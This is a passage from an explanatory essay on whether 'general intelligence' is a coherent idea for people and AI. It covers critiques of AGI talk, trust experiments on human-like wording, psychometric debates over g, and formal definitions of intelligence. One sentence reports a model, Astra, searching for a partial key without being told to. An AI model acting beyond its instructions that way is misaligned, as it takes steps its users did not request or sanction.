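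The remaining fallacy is to treat every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples include GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, which commentators had called a step towards general intelligence. If the phrase means breadth, they were right, because later models in the same series can do far more kinds of task. Deep Blue, the chess computer in another of the examples, only ever played chess. The fallacy is to assume that a success will lead to wider abilities without asking whether the method extends to other tasks.

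Bender and Hanna propose calling ChatGPT a "conversation simulator" or a "text extruding machine" instead. But an extruder just squeezes material through a hole, so the second name assumes an answer to the question of what happens inside ChatGPT, and McDermott's objection applies to it too.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, make a better suggestion, which is to describe what people use a system for, what goes in and what comes out. "Church used the model to turn a scanned cipher into readable French" is accurate and leaves open whether the model understands the text. But it omits that Astra looked for a partial key without being told to, which is hard to report without making the model the subject of a verb such as "search" or "choose". Bender and Inie dislike such sentences because they hide the people responsible for a system. Anyone concerned about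 what a system might do without instructions still needs some way to describe that behavior.

### Whether human-like wording raises trust

Bender and Inie also say that describing AI in human terms promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. Both had worked on an earlier experiment that found little sign of this. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues made up eight pairs of products, including a pair of tutoring apps and a pair of drones, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one using human-like terms and one avoiding them. The human-like versions might describe a system that "knows" or "decides", has "neurons", or "tells" the user things.

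In two studies, 954 people saw these pairs. Each pair had one product with the human-like description and one with the plain description, assigned at random. Some participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some made both choices.

If the wording made no difference, each kind of description should have won about half the choices. On personal trust, the human-like descriptions won 2,544 to 2,441 (51%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. On the quality of output, they won 2,529 to 2,439 (also 51%).

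Some products were exceptions. In the first study, when participants chose which product they would personally trust, they picked the one described in human-like terms 57% of the time for recommender systems and 43% of the time for drones. Words about thinking seemed to raise trust in that study, but the researchers had used them only for recommender systems and personal assistants. When they used such words for tutoring and shopping apps in the second study, the preference disappeared. People may have liked human-like descriptions of certain products, and a few differences would probably arise by chance among so many comparisons.

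Participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and many said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The experiment therefore measured which description people preferred, not how much they trusted either product.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead measured people's opinions before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. They edited the articles to produce two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 815 people in the final sample answered questions such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

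Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the results were ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Of 13 outcomes, 12 favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect, and one was inconclusive. The method did detect a change of opinion in a separate group, who viewed AI's effect on society less favourably after reading openly alarming articles about AI. The Bayes factor for that change was over 147,000.

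The experiment covered one reading session, and a small effect could build up over years of news coverage. More importantly for Bender's argument, the plain versions of the articles still contained terms such as "AI" and "deep learning". Several of the products in Inie and colleagues' experiment also had "AI" in their names under both descriptions. Neither experiment tested the effect of dropping the name "artificial intelligence". Bender and Inie cite other research in which people associated that name with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems", so the name may matter more than the verbs.

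The evidence about the design of machines is stronger. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Waytz and colleagues gave a self-driving vehicle human-like features and found that people trusted it more. In a study of robots by Natarajan and Gombolay, anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of trust. This fits the case of ELIZA, whose users responded to the program's replies and not to anything they had read about it. A regulator who wanted to prevent misplaced trust would have more reason to change how chatbots present themselves than how journalists write about them.

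### The origins of "general intelligence"

Bender and Hanna also object to the idea of general intelligence because of its history. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their book, they call the project of identifying it "inherently racist and ableist to its core". They write that for more than a century people have used the promise of measuring general intelligence to justify inequalities of race, gender and class. In their view, talk of "superintelligence" relies on the same idea of intelligence as a measurable quantity that can be used to rank people and now machines.

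Bender and Hanna's main example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck claimed to find the first signs of AGI in GPT-4. An early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book which argued that differences in intelligence between racial groups are mostly genetic. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the editorial, and 52 psychologists signed it. Bender and Hanna say they told Bubeck about the editorial's contents and context, and that the team quickly removed both the citation and the definition.

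Removing the definition did not change any of GPT-4's answers, so the paper's findings about mathematics and coding were unaffected. Its claim about *general* intelligence was weaker, since Bender and Hanna say the paper no longer had a well-sourced definition of the term. The team seems to have borrowed the original definition without looking closely at where it came from.

The usual reply to such an argument is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is valid. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but that is no reason to doubt the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Evidence that general intelligence does not exist has to come from studying minds and machines, not from the politics of the people who first measured it.

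Ideas of AGI also have more than one origin, and the history of IQ testing doesn't discredit definitions that don't rely on IQ. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI was about replacing people in industrial and military work, and did not mention IQ. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which shares many of the critics' concerns, finds "fractured worldviews" among conceptions of AGI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the term "general intelligence" but denies that an excellent score on an IQ test is grounds for assuming broad abilities.

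If people accepted an idea because it flattered them or justified their position, its long popularity is not evidence that it is true. The idea's history also suggests which assumptions to look for in modern claims, especially that intelligence is one quantity and that it determines who should rank above whom. Goertzel welcomed the link between AGI and the g factor, so it is fair to ask which of these assumptions the concept of AGI shares.

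Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a different argument, about motives. They trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, in work that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. If they are right, the public has a reason to examine what AI companies are trying to achieve, but a company with bad motives could still build a machine that does most people's jobs.

### Phlogiston and word processors

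The philosopher Shannon Vallor attacks the scientific standing of general intelligence by comparing it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. Chemists abandoned the idea once oxygen explained combustion better, and Vallor wants scientists to help push general intelligence out of research and policy in the same way. She says policymakers should stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need but do not yet have.

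*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives a practical reason to agree, arguing that talk of AGI has drawn researchers into controversy instead of helping them settle on shared goals. But Vallor's new question doesn't replace the old one. A government that knew exactly which capabilities its citizens needed might still want to know how soon machines could put many of those citizens out of work.

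The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal but defends AGI as a kind of product. It compares AGI to the word processor. No single scientific property unites everything a word processor does, but people know what the term means, and word processors transformed secretarial work. AGI could similarly be a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks for employers to stop hiring people to do them. The post adds that this does not justify extrapolating "general intelligence" to any future machine.

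The comparison to phlogiston fits claims that treat general intelligence as a hidden cause, such as inferring a model's skill at nursing from its puzzle scores. Claims about the breadth of a model's abilities are more like a chemist's prediction in 1750 that dry straw would burn, which required only experience with straw and no theory of phlogiston.

One can reject general intelligence in machines without rejecting g in people. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the "general intelligence" of AI debates meaningless but explicitly exempts the g factor of psychology. Chemists gave up phlogiston because they had a better explanation of burning, and to give up g in the same way, psychologists would need a better explanation of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

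## The psychologists' case that general intelligence is a statistic and not a faculty

Many psychologists explain the positive correlations between mental tests by supposing that people differ in a single underlying ability. Others have shown that the same pattern could arise without such an ability, and have proposed several alternative explanations.

### How psychologists extract g

To obtain g, psychologists give many people a varied set of tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then look for a weighted sum of the scores that summarises these correlations. The simplest is the first principal component, which captures the most variation among the test-takers. Factor analysis, a closely related technique, focuses on the variation that the tests share.

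For example, the table from doc.surf's *g factor psychometrics* shows the correlations between the boys' results in six subjects in Spearman's 1904 data from the preparatory school. The bottom row gives each subject's "loading", its correlation with g.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
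| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The six loadings roughly reproduce the fifteen correlations. If g accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two subjects should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music, 0.96 times 0.65 is 0.62, and the actual correlation is 0.63. The fit is looser for French and pitch, where the product is 0.59 and the correlation is 0.65.

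Spearman thought that each test measured g plus something unique to that test. Larger studies refuted this by showing that similar tests cluster. Vocabulary, for instance, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several independent abilities, but these turned out to correlate with one another too. Many later models therefore include both g and a layer of narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) states that g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores on a diverse set of tests.

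Kovacs and Conway also point out that a general factor must appear whenever all the correlations are positive. This follows from algebra, whatever the variables measure. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a statistician analyses ten features of different car models and finds that the leading factor is roughly size. Large cars tend to be heavy, long, powerful and expensive. Size is a useful summary of these features, but it isn't a component of the car. The essay also generates random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and repeats this a thousand times. On average, a single factor describes 47% of the variation, about as much as g does in people.

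Krakauer uses "psychometric g" for the statistic and "psychological g" for a single capacity that would produce the correlations between test scores. The positive manifold, the finding that these correlations are positive, guarantees only that psychometric g exists.

### The evidence for a real g

Hundreds of studies have found the positive manifold in many populations and with many kinds of test. This result would be less impressive if each set of tests produced its own g, because g would then depend on which tests the designers chose.

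In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this with 436 adults, mainly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different psychologists had designed with different ideas about the range of human abilities. The tasks included spelling, mental arithmetic, recalling pictures and reassembling cut-up figures. The researchers extracted a g factor from each battery and estimated the correlations between the three factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the result with five batteries.

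This is better evidence than that of some earlier studies, which extracted g from a single set of tests by several methods and found that the results agreed almost perfectly. Johnson and colleagues explain that a theorem from 1938 already implied this agreement, because different weighted sums of the same positively correlated scores tend to agree if all the weights are positive. No such theorem guarantees that g will be the same in separate test batteries.

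Test scores also predict things outside the testing room. Kaufman (2012) compared the g from children's cognitive tests with the g from tests of what they had learned at school, and found an average correlation of 0.83. Krakauer cites evidence that g also predicts job performance and health. The Psychologist reports that about half the variation between people in test-measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

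These findings rule out g being an accident of a particular test's design. They don't establish that it is a single capacity, because a mixture of separate things can also be stable and predict well. *g, a Statistical Myth* gives the hypothetical example of adding people's IQ scores to ratings of their fitness and looks. Since all three help people succeed in life, the total might predict success better than IQ alone, but nobody would take it for a single trait.

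### Thomson's dice

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how a general factor could appear without a general ability. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) uses dice to represent the elements of the mind. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice 36 times to represent 36 boys taking ten tests. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to that test. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five.

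Spearman's formula for detecting a general factor gave a value of 1 if the correlations followed the expected pattern perfectly. Thomson's dice gave an average of 1.04, with the excess over 1 due to a correction for chance errors, so the results from the dice met Spearman's own standard for general intelligence.

Thomson later developed this into a sampling theory, in which each test draws on a sample of many elementary processes. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and that strength in one doesn't predict strength in another. Each test uses a random half, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests will have about 250 processes in common, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general formula. If two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the processes, the expected correlation is √(p₁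 × p₂), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Now take four such tests and rescale each set of scores to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is 4. Because every pair of tests correlates equally, the first principal component gives all four the same weight. The variance it captures, known as the first eigenvalue, is 1 for a test's correlation with itself plus 0.5 for each of the other three:

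1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5

One component therefore accounts for 62.5% of the variation (2.5 divided by 4), although the people in the example differ only in a thousand unrelated ways. With ten tests it would still account for 55%, within the range of 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives for human test scores. Yet all ten tests would have only about one process in common, since each process has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in every test.

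The sampling model also reproduces the findings that realists about g rely on. If tests in different batteries draw on the same pool of processes, they will correlate with each other as highly as tests in the same battery do, and factor analysis will yield one g common to the batteries. If schoolwork and jobs draw on the pool too, test scores will predict success in them. The heritability of g is also consistent with the model. *g, a Statistical Myth* shows that a sum of many separately heritable abilities is itself heritable.

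None of this proves that general ability does not exist. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that it was a fiction, and held only that the correlations could not show whether it existed. *Measuring mental capacity* similarly concludes that a modern version of his theory, the sampling model, is statistically indistinguishable from the g model. The two models nevertheless imply very different things about how the brain works.

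### Objections to sampling

Tredoux argues that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces. Any of the elementary processes that Thomson called "bonds" can in principle contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability. The theory also does not explain how the mind coordinates bonds to solve a problem in several steps.

The complaint about coordination is fair, since the sampling model is not a theory of thinking. But a scientist would look for different things if intelligence were a pool of independent processes than if it were a single ability. Two people with the same total could be strong in completely different processes, so they would not have any one property of the brain to the same degree. Tredoux's description also doesn't fit the dice of 1916, none of which could contribute to more than half the tests.

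A more damaging objection is that purely random sampling makes the tests too uniform. *g, a Statistical Myth* simulates 11 tests that draw on 2,766 independent abilities, and a single factor appears to explain all the correlations. A single factor does not explain all the correlations in real batteries, because similar tests cluster. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, also objected that some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although sampling theory seems to imply that only tests using many processes should be. They noted too that repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all these findings are robust.

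Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but drops the randomness. They propose that tests overlap mostly in executive processes, which direct attention and keep a goal in mind. Picking a synonym and imagining a shape from another angle both require remembering the question and ignoring tempting wrong answers, but only the second requires mental rotation. As Burgoyne (2022) explains, tests in the same area also share processes specific to that area, which is why their scores cluster. When Kovacs and Conway simulated scores this way, without a single general ability, the data still fitted a standard model with g at the top.

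*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes executive processes from g by describing them as several processes, which different tests use in different combinations. It remains to be explained why tasks that test working memory, which relies on these processes, also correlate positively with one another. Kovacs and Conway think the explanation is probably similar, but a realist about general intelligence can ask whether a single capacity underlies the executive processes themselves.

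Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that, if process overlap theory is right, IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect a general one. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Several thermometers agree because the temperature affects them all. A stock market index summarises many share prices, and it rises because they have risen, not the other way round.

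### Abilities that help one another grow

The mutualism model explains the positive manifold by how children's abilities help each other develop. A child with a good short-term memory finds it easier to learn problem-solving strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues used an equation from ecology to show that this mutual help could produce the positive manifold without a single underlying cause. Several species in a lake may similarly flourish together because each benefits the others.

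For each ability i, the model is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of an ability, and dxᵢ/dt is its growth rate. The number aᵢ sets the pace of growth. Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others, which depends on genes and environment. The first term slows growth as the ability approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability j, where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of that help.

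An ability stops growing when xᵢ equals Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is its own limit plus a contribution from each of the other abilities. The main simulation had 16 abilities with an average limit of 3, and every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05. A typical ability therefore ends at 12, because 3 + (15 × 0.05 × 12) = 12. The other 15 abilities together contribute 9 of that 12, although each contributes only 0.6.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 people, whose limits for the 16 abilities were independent of one another. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Without the mutual help, the correlations fell to about zero. They returned to about 0.5 when the researchers, still without it, made the limits correlate, as a g theory would suggest. A researcher could not tell from the test scores alone whether mutual help or correlated limits had produced them.

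In the mutualism model, one person may do well at everything because an exceptional memory helped their other abilities develop, while another may do equally well because language did. No single biological variable would explain both people's scores. The model does not require every ability to help every other, and the correlations between abilities stay mostly positive even if some abilities hinder each other slightly.

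### Evidence from development

Researchers can look for evidence that distinguishes the models by testing the same people more than once. If abilities help one another, a child with a large vocabulary should later improve more at reasoning, and a child who reasons well should learn more words. The leading g theories do not predict this pattern.

Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*. They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model or a model based on investment theory, which holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit,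 Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*. They also ran a simulation to check that such data could have favoured a rival model if that model had been correct.

This is the most direct evidence against explaining the positive manifold by g alone. But both studies observed people without intervening, so something unmeasured, such as a good school, might have contributed to both kinds of gain. They also covered only two abilities. A stronger test would train one ability in randomly chosen children and see whether their other abilities grew faster over the following years. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of learning one skill often spread only weakly, and mainly to related skills. Their model can work with weak links, but these are harder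 to detect.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that g is already stable from about age three, whereas mutualism seems to imply that correlations start low and strengthen through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that this premise is wrong. Two or all three of the explanations could also be true together. Children might inherit somewhat faster nervous systems, develop abilities that reinforce one another, and then take tests that overlap in what they demand. Then g would have several causes, and a single general faculty would explain only some of the correlations.

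### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

The best-known attack on g is *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who accused believers in g of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Thomson's *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951) already had a section on the danger of "reifying" factors. Gould also argued that g depended on an arbitrary choice of method, because Thurstone had described the same correlations using separate abilities and no g.

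Gould's argument about method is weak, because Thurstone's abilities turned out to correlate with one another, and g reappeared as a summary of those correlations. Jensen accused Gould of attacking "straw persons", with some reason. In a 1998 book that Kovacs and Conway quote, Jensen denied that g is a mental process. He wrote that one could discover a process by studying one person, but would have to study several to discover a factor. The charge of reification is fairer against people who talk of g as something in the head that does the thinking.

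Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike. This person could still think, remember and solve problems, but would not have g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also give the example of a man called John. Correlations between test scores support the claim that if John beats most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably beat most people at mental rotation. But the correlations do not show that John used his general intelligence to answer both tests, which is a claim about what happened inside him.

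Evidence from brain damage does not clearly favor either side. Some injuries impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and others do the opposite. Kovacs and Conway regard this as strong evidence against a single ability underlying both. But it shows only that each depends partly on something the other does not. A car's headlights and horn can break separately even though both run off the same battery. Jensen and Eysenck used such injuries to argue against sampling theory, reasoning that tests drawing on many shared processes should deteriorate together.

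Changes in test scores over time raise a similar problem. Kovacs and Conway report that scores on one abstract reasoning test rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If general intelligence had risen, one would expect large gains in all three. Some defenders of g answer that the gains were in specific abilities and g did not change. If so, a person's score on a test closely related to g can be a poor guide to how their g compares with their grandparents'.

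Jensen thought that g reflects a property, such as the speed of mental operations, that affects many abilities. On this view, g can reflect something real without there being a general faculty. However, nobody has found a property that explains enough of the variation in g. One promising candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only 10%.

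### What g would tell an engineer

The psychologist Steven Pinker compares g with horsepower. In his view, g combines many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. Horsepower is a real and useful measure, but it does not explain how cars move. The comparison overstates the case for g in one way, because a mechanic can measure a single engine's horsepower without comparing it with other engines.

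If scientists discovered that g was entirely due to the speed of nerve signals, they would know why some people do better than others on tests, but not how anybody understands a sentence. An engineer who used the discovery as a blueprint might build only a faster pocket calculator, because the blueprint would leave out anything that all healthy brains have equally, even if thinking requires it. Van der Maas and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic. How people do sums and why some do them better are separate questions, and either can be answered without answering the other.

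Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish AI projects that aim only to match what people can do from those that aim to copy how people think. The first kind can use any mechanism that works, so it does not need a theory of human intelligence. The second does need such a theory, but g does not provide it. Serpico and Frixione warn that building a single general-purpose mechanism because humans supposedly have one may be the wrong strategy.

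Their warning applies to the reason for choosing the design, not necessarily to the design itself. A general-purpose learning method might succeed in a machine even if the human mind consists of many specialised processes. Proof that people have a single general faculty would also not show that machines need one. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe AGI as a reflection of the variation shared by AI systems' scores, so their factor at least concerns machines rather than people. But it would only describe how existing systems differ, and an engineer who wanted to build a better one would still have to find out what made the best of them work.

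## The claim that no mind is general, not even the human one

Psychologists who doubt that g is a faculty still accept that people can do many kinds of things. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that this makes people general. They argue that evolution fitted humans to a narrow range of tasks, so AGI is a confused goal and AI research needs a different one. Their co-author Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, had argued in public about the same idea two months earlier with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

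### Specialised by evolution

Goldfeder and colleagues discuss two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and think in abstractions. The other is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because each relies on defining generality by what humans do and then citing humans as the best example of it.

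They argue that natural selection made people good at the narrow range of tasks their ancestors needed to survive, such as moving about, which is why these tasks feel easier than chess. LeCun said in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* that we think we are general because we can only imagine problems we can understand.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player of all time. The best computers play far better, and a program that beats Carlsen is not especially hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

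The chess example shows a lack of depth, not a lack of breadth. A family doctor has a broader practice than a heart surgeon, even though the surgeon is better at operating on hearts. Echolocation, another of their examples, is more relevant, since bats do it well and people can hardly do it at all. But people know about echolocation, and they know that computers plan routes better than they do. They discovered these blind spots with instruments and mathematics. There may be others that nobody can discover, but that possibility is not evidence of how many there are.

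### General or universal

On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that people had invented chess than troubled that they play it imperfectly, and he pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had gone on to produce science and the Boeing 747.

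Goldfeder and colleagues answered that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems. They argued that this holds even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt.

Neither standard helps much in distinguishing a mind from a gadget. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap phone could run any learning program, so Hassabis's theoretical standard would make the phone as general as a person. The standard in the reply is too strict for any physical system to meet. An arbitrary rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits to write down, or about 10³⁰, far more than all the world's computers can store. Every possible machine therefore fails on almost all such rules.

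A more useful question is how much a system can learn with the time and memory it has. Hassabis's remark about chess and aircraft suggests that human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them, although it does not show that they extend to everything.

### Two formal definitions

Universal intelligence is a technical term from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses actions in response. The environment could be a game, an exam or a simulated planet. The agent's universal intelligence is:

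Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

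By this measure, Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at everything except chess. A crude program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats them scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that nobody can build because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

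Legg and Hutter's remarks about people partly support LeCun. They call the human brain "quite specialised" for handling information from the senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. But their choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but even a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

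Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Of two systems that start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent is the one that ends up more skilled. Chollet also adjusts for how much the test differs from the practice:

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that passes the test, and T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice tasks. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. The difficulty is zero if T already passes the test, and it approaches 1 as T becomes less useful for producing S.

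The definition separates skill from intelligence. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, became skilled enough to beat top players by practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet agrees with LeCun that people are general only in a limited sense, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for the East African savannah yet can climb Mount Everest, but they could not function on the surface of Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues consider "general in a limited sense" a contradiction. Ordinary English allows it, though. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind.

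### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a mathematical argument, which LeCun gives in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Dædalus*. He says that the "no free lunch" theorems rule out a completely general intelligence. One of these theorems states that every learning method has the same average accuracy on unseen cases if all possible problems count equally.

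Suppose a learner has to predict whether a café will be busy on four kinds of day: wet weekdays, dry weekdays, wet weekends and dry weekends. Each can be busy or quiet, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The learner sees the answers for the first three kinds of day and guesses the fourth. Whatever those answers are, exactly two of the 16 rules fit them, and the two disagree about dry weekends. If all 16 rules are equally likely, every guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

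Now suppose that real cafés are simpler, and that the weather or the day may matter, but never both. Only six rules remain: always busy, never busy, busy only at weekends, only on weekdays, only in wet weather, or only in dry weather. A learner that assumes one of these rules holds will guess correctly every time. For example, if it learns that the café is quiet on all weekdays and busy on wet weekends, it will predict that dry weekends are busy too. The table compares it with a contrary learner that always makes the opposite guess.

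| Rules | Number of rules | Correct guesses by the learner that expects simple rules | Correct guesses by the contrary learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All others | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The first learner succeeds on simple rules only by failing on most of the others. This trade-off is what "no free lunch" means, and it rules out a learner that is better than all other learners at everything. But the first learner's failures don't matter in practice if cafés never follow the other ten rules.

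Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real-world problems tend to have simple patterns. At most one in 524,288 strings of a given length has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, so a problem picked at random almost never contains a pattern to learn, whereas real data compress well. They took neural networks designed for images and gave them tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks found patterns that carried over to new cases, even though the tables had nothing in common with photographs. GPT-3 also favoured number sequences that short formulas can generate, and similar networks showed the same preference even before training.

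These results explain how one learning method can succeed in very different fields. They do not guarantee that a single system will be good at every task people care about, since some tasks may have too little in common. The theorem does not rule out such a system either, so engineers have to find out by trying.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy could devote almost none to each task if it had to learn infinitely many. This assumes that it learns each one separately, but a child who has learned to read does not have to start again with every book. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but point out that unrelated ones can compete for a network's capacity and make it worse at both. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that purpose.

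It is plausible that, with the same resources, a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's task. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. But they exempt a model that develops specialised parts internally and sends each task to the right one. A single model that did both jobs superbly could therefore count as specialised, which would make their prediction hard to refute.

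### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

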